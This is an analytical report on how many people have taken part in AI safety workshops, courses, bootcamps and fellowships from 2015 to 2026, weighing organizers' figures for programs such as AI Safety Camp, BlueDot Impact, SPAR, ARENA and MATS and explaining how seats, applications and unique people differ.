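# Growth in participant numbers across AI safety entry programs, 2015 to 2026

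## What the programs are and what can be counted

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from systems that act against their makers' intentions or from people who misuse them. Technical researchers in the field study how to train models to do what people want (alignment), read their inner workings (interpretability), test them for dangerous abilities (evaluations) and limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do (AI control). Others work on regulation, computer security or running the field's organizations. MATS, a nonprofit with one of the best-known training programs, recruits for seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and "founding and field-building", which means starting organizations and bringing in more people. Employers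 include AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and small research organizations such as METR and Redwood Research.

Some people get AI safety jobs in the ordinary way, with a degree and an application. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, advises machine-learning researchers with several publications to apply directly for research jobs or only to the top fellowships. It describes the typical participants as scientists from fields such as physics or mathematics who can do research but have written little code, and software engineers who have never done research. A program gives them the skill they lack, a finished piece of work to show, and contact with people already in the field. MATS seeks people whom traditional pipelines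 might overlook, including technical researchers with no machine-learning experience. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run such programs, wrote in April 2026 that a fellowship gives aspiring researchers a track record and a hiring signal, and that people who want to manage projects or run organizations have no equivalent.

Workshops, courses, bootcamps and fellowships have been the main organized ways into AI safety since 2015. There is no official register of participants, so most numbers come from the organizers, who do not all count the same thing.

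### Four kinds of entry program

An entry program is a structured workshop, course, bootcamp, mentored project or fellowship meant to bring people into AI safety work. Workshops last a few days. The other four kinds take up most of a newcomer's time, and their requirements differ considerably.

A course is a taught program of readings and group discussion, usually part-time and online. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, for example, each of the six sessions has two to three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video call with about eight peers and a facilitator. A bootcamp teaches skills in a short, intensive and usually full-time program. At ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator in London, participants write code in pairs, build and train a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), learn to evaluate models and finish with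 a one-week project. ML4Good runs a shorter, more introductory bootcamp for cohorts of about 20.

In a mentored project, participants do research part-time under an experienced supervisor, often alongside a job or a degree. The largest such program is the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which Kairos runs remotely. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Research fellowships also pair participants with mentors, but they are often full-time and paid. MATS is the standard example, and AI companies have begun to run their own fellowships.

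| Kind | Example | Length | Pay | Selectivity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | 30 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | None; free to attend | Easy to enter, by the *Roadmap*'s estimate | Many groups of about 8 |
| Bootcamp | ARENA, October 2026 round | 4–5 weeks, full-time | No stipend; travel, housing and meals covered | Application, coding test, interview | About 30 |
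| Mentored project | SPAR, fall 2025 round | 3 months, part-time | None | About 20% for people who applied to 3–5 projects | 309 |
| Research fellowship | MATS | 12 weeks, full-time | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel (winter 2027) | About 5% (summer 2026) | 120 planned (summer 2026) |

Organizers call both SPAR and MATS "fellowships", so a "fellow" in a published total may be someone who works part-time from home without pay or someone who has moved to Berkeley for three months on a stipend. The *Roadmap* describes the paid, on-site fellowships as "essentially full-time researcher positions". It places the Anthropic Fellows Program, which accepted 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications in fall 2025 (under 1.6%), at the most selective end.

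### The route from course to job

Kairos and Constellation describe a "well-worn trajectory" for researchers that runs from a BlueDot course to ARENA, SPAR, MATS, and then a job as a junior researcher. The *Roadmap* gives nearly the same order and explains that people need credentials from the less selective programs to get into the more selective ones. It also warns that one part-time project may not produce a strong result, so a newcomer will probably do several in a row.

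Organizers encourage participants to move through the same sequence of programs. BlueDot Impact lists ARENA, SPAR and MATS among the next steps for its alumni. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends the ARENA curriculum to technical applicants, and ARENA advertises alumni who have gone on to MATS. When a program works as its organizers intend, its graduates enter another program and are counted again. Many people skip steps or stop after the first, and only records of individuals can show how often people complete the whole sequence.

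### Units of counting

Organizers publish numbers in at least six units, and a number in one unit cannot stand in for a number in another.

**Applications** are the largest count and the least informative. One person can apply to several programs in a season and, within SPAR, to several projects in one round. SPAR evaluates each project application separately, and in fall 2025 its most popular project drew 249 applications while its least popular drew five. Among people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Dividing places by project applications would give a much lower figure than any of these, because people who sent several applications could fill only one place. Kairos reported in 2026 that SPAR had received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months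 earlier, but did not specify whether it was counting people or submissions. Applicants also come back from year to year. MATS says it routinely accepts candidates "after applying numerous times".

An **offer** is an organizer's decision to admit someone, which the person can decline and the organizer can revise. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant describes being rejected by every SPAR project, hearing from two surprised mentors, and getting a place after contacting Kairos. MATS did not make the applicant an offer, so this person appears in two programs' applicant pools but only one program's intake.

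**Participants** are the people who start. Announced plans are a poor guide to their number. SPAR expected to accept "over 200 mentees" in fall 2025, and Kairos later gave the size of that round as 309. **Completions** are fewer than participants because some people drop out. BlueDot Impact states that it has "trained 10,000+ people" since 2022, but it does not define "trained" on its course page, and many people who start a free online course may not finish it.

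A **seat** is one place taken by one person in one round of one program. A **unique person** is an individual counted once, however many seats they have taken. Throughput, the number of seats completed in a year, measures how much training the programs deliver, not how many people have entered the field. Counting people requires matching names across organizers, and each organizer keeps its own records. Kairos is piloting a shared database called Talent Commons with several US organizations, which might eventually make the matching easier, though people will be able to opt out.

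### One person, four seats

Maya, an invented software engineer, follows the organizers' route exactly. She takes a BlueDot course in October 2024, attends ARENA in spring 2025, and joins a SPAR project that autumn after applying to five. MATS rejects her once, then admits her for summer 2026. She starts work as a junior researcher in October 2026.

| Year | Programs | Seats | People active that year | People new to the field |
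|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | BlueDot course | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | ARENA, SPAR | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 | MATS | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A tally of seats counts Maya as four entrants. Removing duplicates within each year still counts her once in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, so adding the annual figures counts her three times. Only a count that tracks people across years counts her once. A count of applications would include nine from her: one for the course, one for ARENA, five for SPAR and two for MATS.

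The number of unique people is *S* ÷ *m*, where *S* is the number of seats and *m* is the average number of seats per person. With 1,000 seats and an average of 1.25 seats per person, there are 800 people. For Maya alone, *m* is 4.

Repeat attendance always makes a seat count larger than the number of people, but it distorts growth only when *m* changes from year to year. If 100 newcomers arrive every year and go from taking one program each to taking two, seats double while the number of newcomers stays the same. Some increase in *m* is likely because people have more programs to choose from. Kairos and Constellation count more than 20 research fellowships launched over the past few years.

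### Annual and cumulative, stock and flow

Many of the best-known figures are cumulative. MATS reported in its call for summer 2026 applicants that it had supported 446 fellows over four years, and BlueDot Impact's figure of 10,000 covers everyone since 2022. A cumulative total keeps rising even while a program shrinks. Subtracting an earlier dated total from a later one gives an annual figure only if the organizer used the same definition for both.

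Figures for a single round can understate a program's annual intake. ARENA accepts about 30 people at a time, but it scheduled three rounds in 2026 (ARENA 7.0 in January, 8.0 in May and 9.0 in October), which would make the year's intake about 90 if all three were the same size. Some totals also combine different programs. Kairos wrote in 2025 that it had trained "over 600 people" in its first year, a figure that includes both SPAR mentees and students in Pathfinder, its program for organizers of university AI safety groups.

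The number of people employed in AI safety on a given day is a stock, and the number of fellows in a year is a flow. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus the people who were hired, minus the people who left. Kairos and Constellation put the stock of researchers at a few thousand and the expected flow of fellows in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. These figures don't imply that the field is about to double, because the count of fellows is a count of seats. Some seats go to people who take two programs in the year, some to people who will never work in the field, and others to people who already do. Maya, for example, counts four times in the flow over the three years and once in the stock, from October 2026.

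### Which programs belong in the count

A program counts if it accepts outside applications, has a structure such as a curriculum, a cohort or a mentor, and aims to bring people into the field. University degrees and ordinary jobs do not qualify, because most people take them for other reasons or after they have already entered the field. Conferences do not qualify because they do not train the people who attend. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* describes a similar separation at the directory AISafety.com, whose staff split their listings into a page for events and a page for programs. Self-study is also excluded, even when it follows a program's material. Someone who works through ARENA's public exercises alone learns what a participant learns, but does not take a place in the program that could be counted.

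*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) applies similar conditions and adds two, that a program must be free or funded and that it must still be operating. The second suits a directory for applicants, but in a history it would leave out every program that has closed and make the early years look emptier than they were.

A few programs are borderline cases. The MATS Residency, which Larkin includes, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for six to 24 months and takes up to 30 researchers a year to pursue their own agendas. It is closer to a job than to an entry program, and counting it as both training and employment in a comparison of the two would count the same people twice. Algoverse, a research-training company, runs a free AI safety fellowship that qualifies and a larger tuition-funded AI research program that does not, although its founder says that much of the larger program's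 work is related to safety. The Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 people who want to run projects rather than do research, qualifies because it is open and structured and aims to place newcomers in the field.

Some ways of widening the definition of an entry program add far more to the totals than others. Kairos and Constellation estimate that counting non-research fellowships as well as research ones adds about seven programs and 300 fellows a year. Widening the subject matter adds more programs. *Various*, a fellowship list on the effective altruism movement's website, has more than 60 entries and includes adjacent fields such as biosecurity and forecasting. A single program's scope can also change, as when SPAR added biosecurity projects in spring 2026, so part of that round's growth may reflect its wider subject matter.

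Courses affect the total far more than any other kind of program. BlueDot Impact's cumulative 10,000 students are more than 20 times MATS's 446, so any total that includes both is mostly a count of BlueDot's students. Counting a 30-hour course and a 12-week fellowship as one seat each also hides a large difference in the amount of training. A combined total is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the number for each kind of program.

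## Organizers' records of the early workshops and camps, from 2015

The programs that began between 2015 and 2020 were far smaller than BlueDot Impact's online courses. Most took between 10 and 30 people at a time, usually in one building for a few days or weeks. Of the three main series, only AI Safety Camp has a participant count for nearly every edition. For the MIRI Summer Fellows Program and the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, the organizers gave a minimum size, a typical size and a frequency, which are enough to estimate participant numbers for some years but not others.

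### The MIRI and CFAR workshops

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known for its theoretical work on aligning superintelligent AI. In 2015 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, announced a three-week program for MIRI, to be held that July. The program aimed to improve participants' skill in technical alignment research. Applicants had an admissions interview, and those invited attended for free. CFAR would hold the program only if it found at least 14 good participants. The announcement came before the program, so it does not include the number who attended.

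The program became an annual event, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, and later ran for two weeks with a heavy emphasis on mathematics. The organizers' notices do not give attendance for any year. It is reasonable to infer one cohort of 14 or more in 2015, but using the same number for later summers is an assumption.

CFAR also tried a single workshop called "CFAR for ML" (machine learning) in September 2016, funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Participants took most of a standard CFAR workshop and then spent an extra day discussing AI alignment. A CFAR organizer later implied that about 23 people attended when comparing it with the smaller workshops that followed. The workshop is a borderline entry program because only the last day was about AI.

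Those smaller workshops were the AI Risk for Computer Scientists series, which CFAR and MIRI ran together from February 2018. MIRI's web page for the series describes four days at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. The program mixed reasoning techniques with sessions on forecasting, where the technical problems might lie and possible research paths. The organizers reported about nine workshops a year in one statement and roughly one every two months in another. Typical attendance was about 15, which gives about 90 seats a year at the slower pace and 135 at the faster one.

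That range is calculated from round numbers. It also counts seats, and the notices do not show how many people came twice or had already attended the summer program. MIRI aimed the workshops at "people interested in reasoning about AI risk", a wider group than people planning to change careers, so a seat here is weaker evidence of entry into the field than a seat in a research program. MIRI added a notice that, as of 2023, it was not actively planning more workshops.

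### AI Safety Camp, edition by edition

AI Safety Camp began at a conference in London in November 2017. Linda Linsefors, a physicist looking for other newcomers to do safety research with, started recruiting people there for a shared research retreat. Volunteers planned a small pilot in a rented 12-person apartment on Gran Canaria, but booked an entire hostel when more than 30 people applied. Participants formed teams around research topics, prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together for ten days.

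The organizers wanted people who already believed AI safety mattered and needed practice. Many of the first participants were already junior researchers or had chosen the field, and at least two changed their career plans toward AI safety afterward. Most participants at that first camp were therefore not new entrants to the field.

AI Safety Camp keeps a running document with statistics for each edition. The table gives its figures up to the tenth edition. From 2023 the camp had research leads, who propose a project and recruit a team for it. The organizers count them separately from team members.

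| Edition | Dates | Place | Team applicants | Accepted | Joined | Research leads | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apr 2018 | Gran Canaria | 31 | 27 | 20 | – | 5 |
| 2 | Oct 2018 | Near Prague | 57 | 37 | 27 | – | 10 |
| 3 | Apr–May 2019 | Madrid | 69 | 40 | 28 | – | 9 |
| 4 | May 2020 | Online | 36 | 32 | 24 | – | 6 |
| 5 | Jan–May 2021 | Online | 39 | 23 | 22 | – | 12 |
| 6 | Jan–Jun 2022 | Online | 229 | 49 | 45 | – | 13 |
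| 7 | Oct 2022 | Near Prague | Invitation only | 12 | 11 | – | 3 |
| 8 | Jan–Jun 2023 | Online | 219 | 81 | 65 | 14 | 16 |
| 9 | Jan–Apr 2024 | Online | 240 | 156 | 122 | 24 | 29 |
| 10 | Jan–Apr 2025 | Online | 418 | 173 | 156 | 31 | 31 |
| 11 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Online | No count | No count | No count | No count | 29 planned |

With research leads included, the camp filled 47 seats in 2018, 28 in 2019, 24 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. It then filled 56 in 2022, 79 in 2023, 146 in 2024 and 187 in 2025.

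These figures are accurate to within about 10%, judging by the cases where the organizers published a second number. A month after the first camp, they reported 32 applications, 25 acceptances and 21 participants, compared with 31, 27 and 20 in the statistics document. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives 159 participants for the ninth edition, 13 more than the document's team members and leads combined. External collaborators, whom the organizers had stopped distinguishing from team members by then, may explain some of the gap. AI Safety Camp's fundraising appeal for the tenth edition claimed 251 participants over the first eight. The table's rows add up to 242 without research leads and 256 with them.

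#### The move online

The organizers replaced a planned Toronto camp with a virtual one in May 2020. Applications fell from 69 to 36, and the number of participants fell from 28 to 24 and then to 22 in 2021, the year a Cambridge group started a much larger online seminar.

The camp's length changed first. The 2020 camp kept the ten-day format, but the 2021 edition ran part-time for four months, and the online editions since then have lasted between three and five and a half months. Participants could now fit a project around a degree or a job. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), based on an independent alignment researcher's interviews with participants and mentors, puts a team's work at about a hundred hours. That is roughly three times the hours of BlueDot's 30-hour course and a fifth of those in a 12-week fellowship at 40 hours a week.

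Online camps were also cheaper to run. The organizers spent €579 per participant on Gran Canaria and €750 in Madrid. In 2022 they spent $67 per participant on operations for the online sixth edition and about $2,000 each on the 11 people at the in-person seventh. By 2024 the whole camp cost $160 to operate, and the only other expense the organizers recorded was $93,600 in stipends.

#### Growth after 2021

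Applications rose from 39 for the 2021 edition to 229 for the 2022 edition, and the camp doubled in size. Its organizers do not explain the jump. Applications then stayed almost level, at 219 in 2023 and 240 in 2024, while the number of people accepted rose from 49 in the first half of 2022 to 156 in 2024. The camp therefore grew over those two years by accepting a larger share of team applicants, which rose from 21% in 2022 to 37% in 2023 and 65% in 2024.

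The research-lead format allowed fewer organizers to run larger camps. Six organizers ran the first camp for 20 people, and two ran the ninth for about 150. Before 2023 the organizers assessed every applicant themselves, which AI Safety Camp called the most time-consuming part of running the program, and they were often unsure whether someone suited a project that needed specific skills. Research leads now write the questions for their own projects and interview the candidates.

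In 2025 the applicant pool also grew, to 418, and the acceptance rate fell back to 41%. Between the camp's first and tenth editions, team applications rose thirteenfold and seats, including leads, rose about ninefold.

There is no participant count for the eleventh edition, which AI Safety Camp (2025) announced as a three-month online program from January to April 2026. On a donation page, AI Safety Camp reported that it had accepted 19 of 31 research proposals and was preparing 10 more projects on stopping or pausing AI development, for a total of 29. Extrapolating from the 2025 average of six people per project gives about 175 seats, but the true figure could differ by dozens. The twelfth edition was still recruiting in late 2026, with team applications open from November 13 to 29, according to Larkin.

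#### Acceptances, completions and returns

In the first four camps, 136 people were offered places and 99 took part, so counting offers would overstate attendance by more than a third. The 40 people accepted for the Madrid camp included seven organizers, five of whom had been participants before.

Only the ninth edition has completion figures. Of the 122 team members who started, 108 (89%) remained at the end. The tenth edition's entry repeats the 108, along with the ninth's costs and feedback scores, and the organizers marked fields they still had to fill in. Its 108 is therefore a placeholder and does not measure how many people finished in 2025.

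The statistics document ends with totals of about 402 people who "left camp", meaning finished, and about 39 repeat attendants. The first total matches the number who joined the first nine editions, including the 38 research leads of 2023 and 2024, so it appears to exclude the tenth edition and include people who dropped out. If each of the 39 came back exactly once, the 402 places went to about 363 people, an average of 1.11 places per person. Some alumni returned as research leads, making up four of the 14 leads in 2023 and at least nine of the 31 in 2025.

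#### Outside evaluation

The fullest assessment of the camp is *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) by Arb Research, a research consultancy that the camp's organizers commissioned. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin surveyed participants and tracked what they did afterward. They concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, and that the camp contributes most by producing researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The organizers claimed 251 participants for the first eight editions, so the estimate implies 13 to 25 researchers in five years.

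The evaluation is not fully independent. According to Arb's conflict-of-interest note, both of its directors, including Yagudin, are alumni of the camp. Holton's investigation was independent, according to the note, but the directors and the camp's organizers could comment on the report before publication. Skeptics on the Effective Altruism Forum also argued that a count of new researchers is a poor measure of what a program achieves, because a few people produce most of the valuable research in any field. This objection does not affect whether the 5–10% figure is accurate.

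The organizers' list of alumni careers gives a rough check on Arb's estimate. In its appeal for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp listed posts that add up to 29 jobs and at least 16 founding roles, besides internships and scholarships. Those 45 positions equal 11% of the 402 seats in the first nine editions, a little above Arb's range. The list could overstate the share of alumni who became researchers, because someone who changed employers could appear twice and because it includes advocacy groups such as Pause AI that employ few researchers. It could also understate the share, because it omits careers the organizers never heard about. The list is therefore compatible with Arb's estimate but does not confirm it.

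### Why the early record is thin

The early programs were small enough for organizers to know everyone by name, so they needed no system for counting participants. Their records became less complete as the numbers grew. All 20 participants in the first AI Safety Camp filled out a feedback form, compared with 19 of 45 in the sixth edition and 44 of 122 in the ninth.

Invitation-only events left even fewer records. The organizers of the seventh camp collected feedback only in person, and AI Safety Camp notes that its operations coordinator did not enter the actual costs at the time. Events without open applications also have no applicant counts to indicate demand.

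Funding problems caused some of the gaps. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed many AI safety projects, AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 in case creditors claimed it back. Its operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organizers ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

The organizers wrote most of what they published for donors, who want evidence of results. Appeals for AI Safety Camp list papers, grants, new organizations and jobs. The appeal for the tenth edition also gave a cumulative participant total. The appeal for the eleventh described a seven-year track record but did not give a total, and neither did the fundraiser for the twelfth in 2026, which promised to spend donations on salaries, project support and "up to $1k per project in tools and compute". None of the three gave participant numbers by year, which would have shown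 that the camp shrank from 47 seats in 2018 to 22 in 2021.

Old websites describe some events in enough detail to establish that they happened, but do not give the number of participants. The AI Risk for Computer Scientists page, which remained online after the workshops stopped, gives the format and venue. The *Past events* list kept by AI Safety Support, an organization that helped newcomers, has dates, platforms and enthusiastic comments for an online unconference in April 2021.

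### Annual seats, 2015 to 2020

Only AI Safety Camp's 99 seats in 2018, 2019 and 2020 come from a count of each edition. The other figures below are round numbers or products of round numbers, and the last column lists what is missing.

| Year | Seats with a published count | Seats calculated from organizers' statements | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | None | 14 or more (MIRI Summer Fellows) | Actual attendance |
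| 2016 | None | About 23 (CFAR for ML) | MIRI Summer Fellows |
| 2017 | None | None | MIRI Summer Fellows |
| 2018 | 47 (AI Safety Camp) | 90–135 (AI Risk for Computer Scientists) | MIRI Summer Fellows; a summer school in Prague |
| 2019 | 28 (AI Safety Camp) | 90–135 (AI Risk for Computer Scientists) | MIRI Summer Fellows |
| 2020 | 24 (AI Safety Camp) | None | Both MIRI series |

If each summer program had at least the 14 participants CFAR required in 2015, the known programs filled about 15 to 40 seats a year from 2015 to 2017, about 150 to 195 in 2018 and about 130 to 180 in 2019. For 2020, the only reliable figure is AI Safety Camp's 24. The pandemic ruled out the usual residential format for much of that year, and it is unclear from the organizers' statements how many workshops took place before it or whether any moved online.

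These events therefore had roughly tens of seats a year at the start of the period and between one and two hundred in 2018 and 2019. Both estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because they leave out the Prague summer school, whose attendance is missing, and any small workshop that left no public record. They may still overstate the number of different people who attended, since the same few organizations ran most of the events and recruited from the same circle. No published list shows how many people attended more than one.

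## Organizers' records of courses and bootcamps

In the summer of 2021, an online seminar run from Cambridge, England, accepted 168 people, more than seven times as many as joined AI Safety Camp that year. EA Cambridge, the city's effective altruism group, already hosted an AI safety discussion group, but its regular members had large gaps in their knowledge and newcomers often gave up. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote a structured curriculum to replace it, and ten leaders of local AI safety groups tested the material from January to March. The organizers expected about 50 applications for the summer round and received about 260 (they recorded both 258 and 268). Lockdowns may have increased applications by making virtual programs more attractive. Participants met weekly for seven weeks in groups of about five, and 28 facilitators led the discussions.

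The group ran the course again in early 2022, and that August some of its staff founded BlueDot Impact. BlueDot's published totals are hard to reconcile, starting with those for 2022.

### The 2022 course

The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists a first AI safety course with 400 participants in 2022. The organizers of the alignment course that began that January reported 450 applications and 342 offers. A course cannot have more participants than offers, so the 400 must include people who were not in that course.

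The figure may include participants in the governance course that ran alongside the alignment course, or it may include facilitators. The 2021 seminar had one facilitator for every six participants. At that ratio, 342 participants would have needed 57 facilitators, for a total of 399. The organizers had sometimes included facilitators in their counts before, as when they described the 2021 seminar as having about 200 people. The match suggests that they did so again, but BlueDot has not explained the figure.

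The figure of 342 counts everyone who received an offer, not only those who started. BlueDot treated them all as participants by using 342 as the base when it reported that 37% of the course's alumni were working in AI safety two years later.

### Annual or cumulative?

BlueDot's timeline continues with 900 people "trained" in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. It has no number for 2025 and does not specify whether each figure is annual or cumulative, though BlueDot's other statements help to clarify this.

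In March 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* reported over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022. In a funding appeal that June, BlueDot Impact wrote that it had trained 2,000 people to date, including 800 in 2023, and expected to train about 3,000 in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025. By summer 2025 the total was over 5,000, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved a copy of BlueDot's homepage on March 20, 2026, and the wiki's page *BlueDot Impact* shows "6,000+ alumni". BlueDot Impact's undated profile on a recruitment site, also titled *Who we are*, gives a total of over 7,000 people trained. In November 2026, BlueDot Impact listed more than 10,000 alumni on its homepage.

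The table shows four ways to read the timeline and the annual numbers that each implies.

| Reading | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 | Total at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure is annual | 400 | 900 | 3,500 | 10,000+ in 2026 alone | 4,800 |
| Every figure is cumulative | 400 | 500 | 2,600 | 6,500+ | 3,500 |
| Only the 2026 figure is cumulative | 400 | 900 | 3,500 | 5,200+ | 4,800 |
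| The 2024 and 2026 figures are cumulative | 400 | 900 | 2,200 | 6,500+ | 3,500 |

The 2026 figure must be cumulative. If BlueDot had trained 10,000 people in 2026 alone, its total would have passed 14,800 even without counting 2025, which is incompatible with 6,000 alumni in March and 10,000 in November. Totals of 6,000 and 7,000 fit growth from 5,000 in 2025 to 10,000 in 2026.

The 2023 figure of 900 is almost certainly annual. If it were cumulative, only 500 people would have taken part in 2023, well short of the 800 that BlueDot reported to donors. A pilot course on pandemics had 100 participants that year, which may explain the difference between 800 and 900.

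BlueDot's 2024 intake was between 2,200 and 3,500, more likely in the lower half of that range. The timeline's identical wording for 2023 and 2024 and the forecast of 3,000 both suggest that 3,500 is an annual figure. However, 3,500 participants in 2024 would have brought the total to 4,800 by December, only a few hundred short of the "over 5,000" BlueDot announced the following summer. BlueDot probably took in more than a few hundred people in between, since it ran a five-day introductory course almost every week in early 2025. A count from March 2025 also put the previous year's participants at about 2,500.

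None of the readings explains the figure of 2,000 graduates in March 2024. BlueDot could have trained at most 1,300 people by the end of 2023, and its spring alignment course had only just started. The figure may include people who had enrolled but not finished, or people missing from the timeline.

#### The jump in 2026

BlueDot's totals imply very uneven growth after 2024. They put its intake from the start of 2025 to March 2026 at between 1,200 and 2,500 people, far below the 5,000 it had forecast for 2025 alone. It added about 4,000 more in the next eight months, or about 500 a month.

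Some acceleration is plausible. BlueDot launched monthly courses and raised $25 million in 2025, and an advertisement by the recruiter Jack & Jill gives a goal of training more than 1,000 people a month. But out-of-date web pages could also make growth look more sudden than it was. One file on BlueDot's website describing its courses still lists "over 5,000" people trained and $35 million raised, about half the $71 million on the current *About us* page. If the March 2026 homepage was similarly out of date, more of the growth belongs in 2025. It is safer to treat the two years as one period with at least 5,200 to 6,500 new participants.

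Even the latest total is uncertain. BlueDot Impact's course page, *AGI Strategy*, lists "10,000+ alumni" in one place and 12,000 people trained in another. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) The larger number could count course enrollments and the smaller one individual people, since BlueDot expects most students to take *AGI Strategy* and then a more specialized course. That would make the average about 1.2 courses per person. Alternatively, someone may have updated one number and missed the other.

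#### Changes in what a seat means

BlueDot's totals cover biosecurity as well as AI safety and governance. BlueDot has given the number of biosecurity students only for the 2023 pilot, which had 100, so its AI safety total is below 10,000 by an unknown amount.

The courses have also become shorter. In March 2024 all of them took about five hours a week for two to three months, or roughly 40 to 60 hours. By late 2026 they took between 25 and 40 hours, and students could finish one in an intensive week. *AGI Strategy*, where most people start, takes 25 hours. Someone who took a place in 2026 may have studied for half as long as someone who took one in 2023, although both count as one person trained.

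A much shorter course could change the total more. *The Future of AI* is a self-paced introduction that takes about two hours, and in 2025 BlueDot planned to have about 100,000 people a year taking it by 2027. *About us* gives the 10,000 figure for "cohort-based courses", in which students meet in groups, so the total probably excludes people who took the introduction on their own. If BlueDot counted them and met its target, it would add about ten times its current total in one year.

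### Enrollments and completions

At the start of 2023, BlueDot did not track attendance or know whether students had done the reading. Its earliest totals can therefore only be enrollments, even where it calls the people "graduates". The 2021 seminar has better records, which show that about 120 of the 168 people accepted (71%) attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

The best completion data come from two alignment courses in 2024, which Adam Jones ran and reviewed in detail. The March round drew over a thousand applications. BlueDot required accepted applicants to confirm their places by submitting their availability. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that 93% of those who did so reached the first session. A count of confirmed places would thus be about 7% higher than a count of people who turned up.

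More people left during the course, which had an average drop-out rate of 17%, according to Jones (2024), *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions, undergraduates 5.9 and high-school students 4.5. Jones planned to keep giving priority to professionals, so admissions decisions could account for part of any later rise in completion.

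In Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, he compared the two rounds and an earlier one from February 2023:

| Alignment course | Attended session 8 | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Not tracked | 17% |
| March 2024 | 71% | 36% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% |

Attendance at the eighth session shows how many people stayed for most of the taught part. Project submissions are a stricter test, because students had to produce something over the following four weeks. If the June course had 400 students, the number per round that BlueDot used in its 2024 budget, about 270 would have stayed until session 8 and the course would have received about 200 projects.

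In June Jones kept people in the same groups for the project phase, introduced templates and asked participants to set goals and review each other's work, so the rise in submissions does not mean that BlueDot selected more committed students. Attendance fell slightly, which he thought might be because the course was a week longer.

Certificates could provide a third measure, but BlueDot does not use them to define its totals. In March 2024 it gave them to people who attended almost all the taught sessions, or who attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. The completion rates from 2024 cannot be applied directly to the newer courses, since finishing five consecutive days is a different commitment from finishing three months of weekly meetings.

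### University and local reading groups

BlueDot publishes its curricula, and other groups use them without going through its application process. In June 2024 it estimated that roughly 100 student groups were running their own versions, including groups at Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. It had given a similar estimate for local groups that March.

BlueDot has not published the number of students in these groups, and many of the groups probably keep no lasting record. BlueDot put six to nine students in each discussion group at the time. If every student group ran one discussion group of that size, they would have had 600 to 900 participants in total, about as many as BlueDot itself trained in 2023. This is a rough minimum, since a student group that ran several discussion groups or repeated the course each term would have had more.

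AI Safety Collab, a volunteer-run network that helps local groups run courses, is one of the few to have published counts. AIS Collab Germany recorded three rounds:

| Round | Applied | Accepted | Active | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | 118 | Over 95% | 63 | 30 |
| Summer 2024 | 83 | 82 | 60 | 38 |
| Spring 2025 | 372 | 312 | 236 | Round still running |

The organizers counted someone as active in the 2023 and 2024 rounds if they attended at least one session. In winter 2023, 55 of the 118 applicants attended none, so a total based on admissions would have been almost twice the number who took part. About half of the active participants finished that round (30 of 63), and almost two-thirds finished the summer 2024 round (38 of 60).

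For spring 2025 the organizers counted as "active" anyone they had assigned to a group, a looser definition than before, so some of the 236 active participants may never have attended. The organizers described the growth since the previous summer as roughly fivefold, but applications grew by a factor of 4.5 and the active count by a factor of 3.9. The looser definition may explain part of the growth in the active count. The program began in Germany, but by spring 2025 it had 32 participants in London and only 12 in Berlin.

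BlueDot said in 2024 that it would give local groups access to its course platform in 2025, partly to learn who was studying at universities. If it did and included those students in its own totals, some of the later growth would come from counting people whom earlier totals had missed.

### Bootcamps and the Center for AI Safety's course

Bootcamp records are easier to interpret because cohorts are small and organizers have to house each participant. ARENA had around 90 seats in 2026 and held its ninth round that October. If all nine rounds had the current size of about 30 seats, the program would have had about 270 seats in total. The real number is probably somewhat different, since earlier rounds may have been larger or smaller.

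ML4Good (2026) announced four European bootcamps for September and October, two technical and two on governance and strategy. Each lasted eight days and had room for about 20 people, for about 80 seats in all. The organizers described these as "four more" bootcamps, so about 80 seats is a minimum for the year. They also expected to add one in East Asia. ML4Good looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course, so many of its participants will already be counted in another organizer's total.

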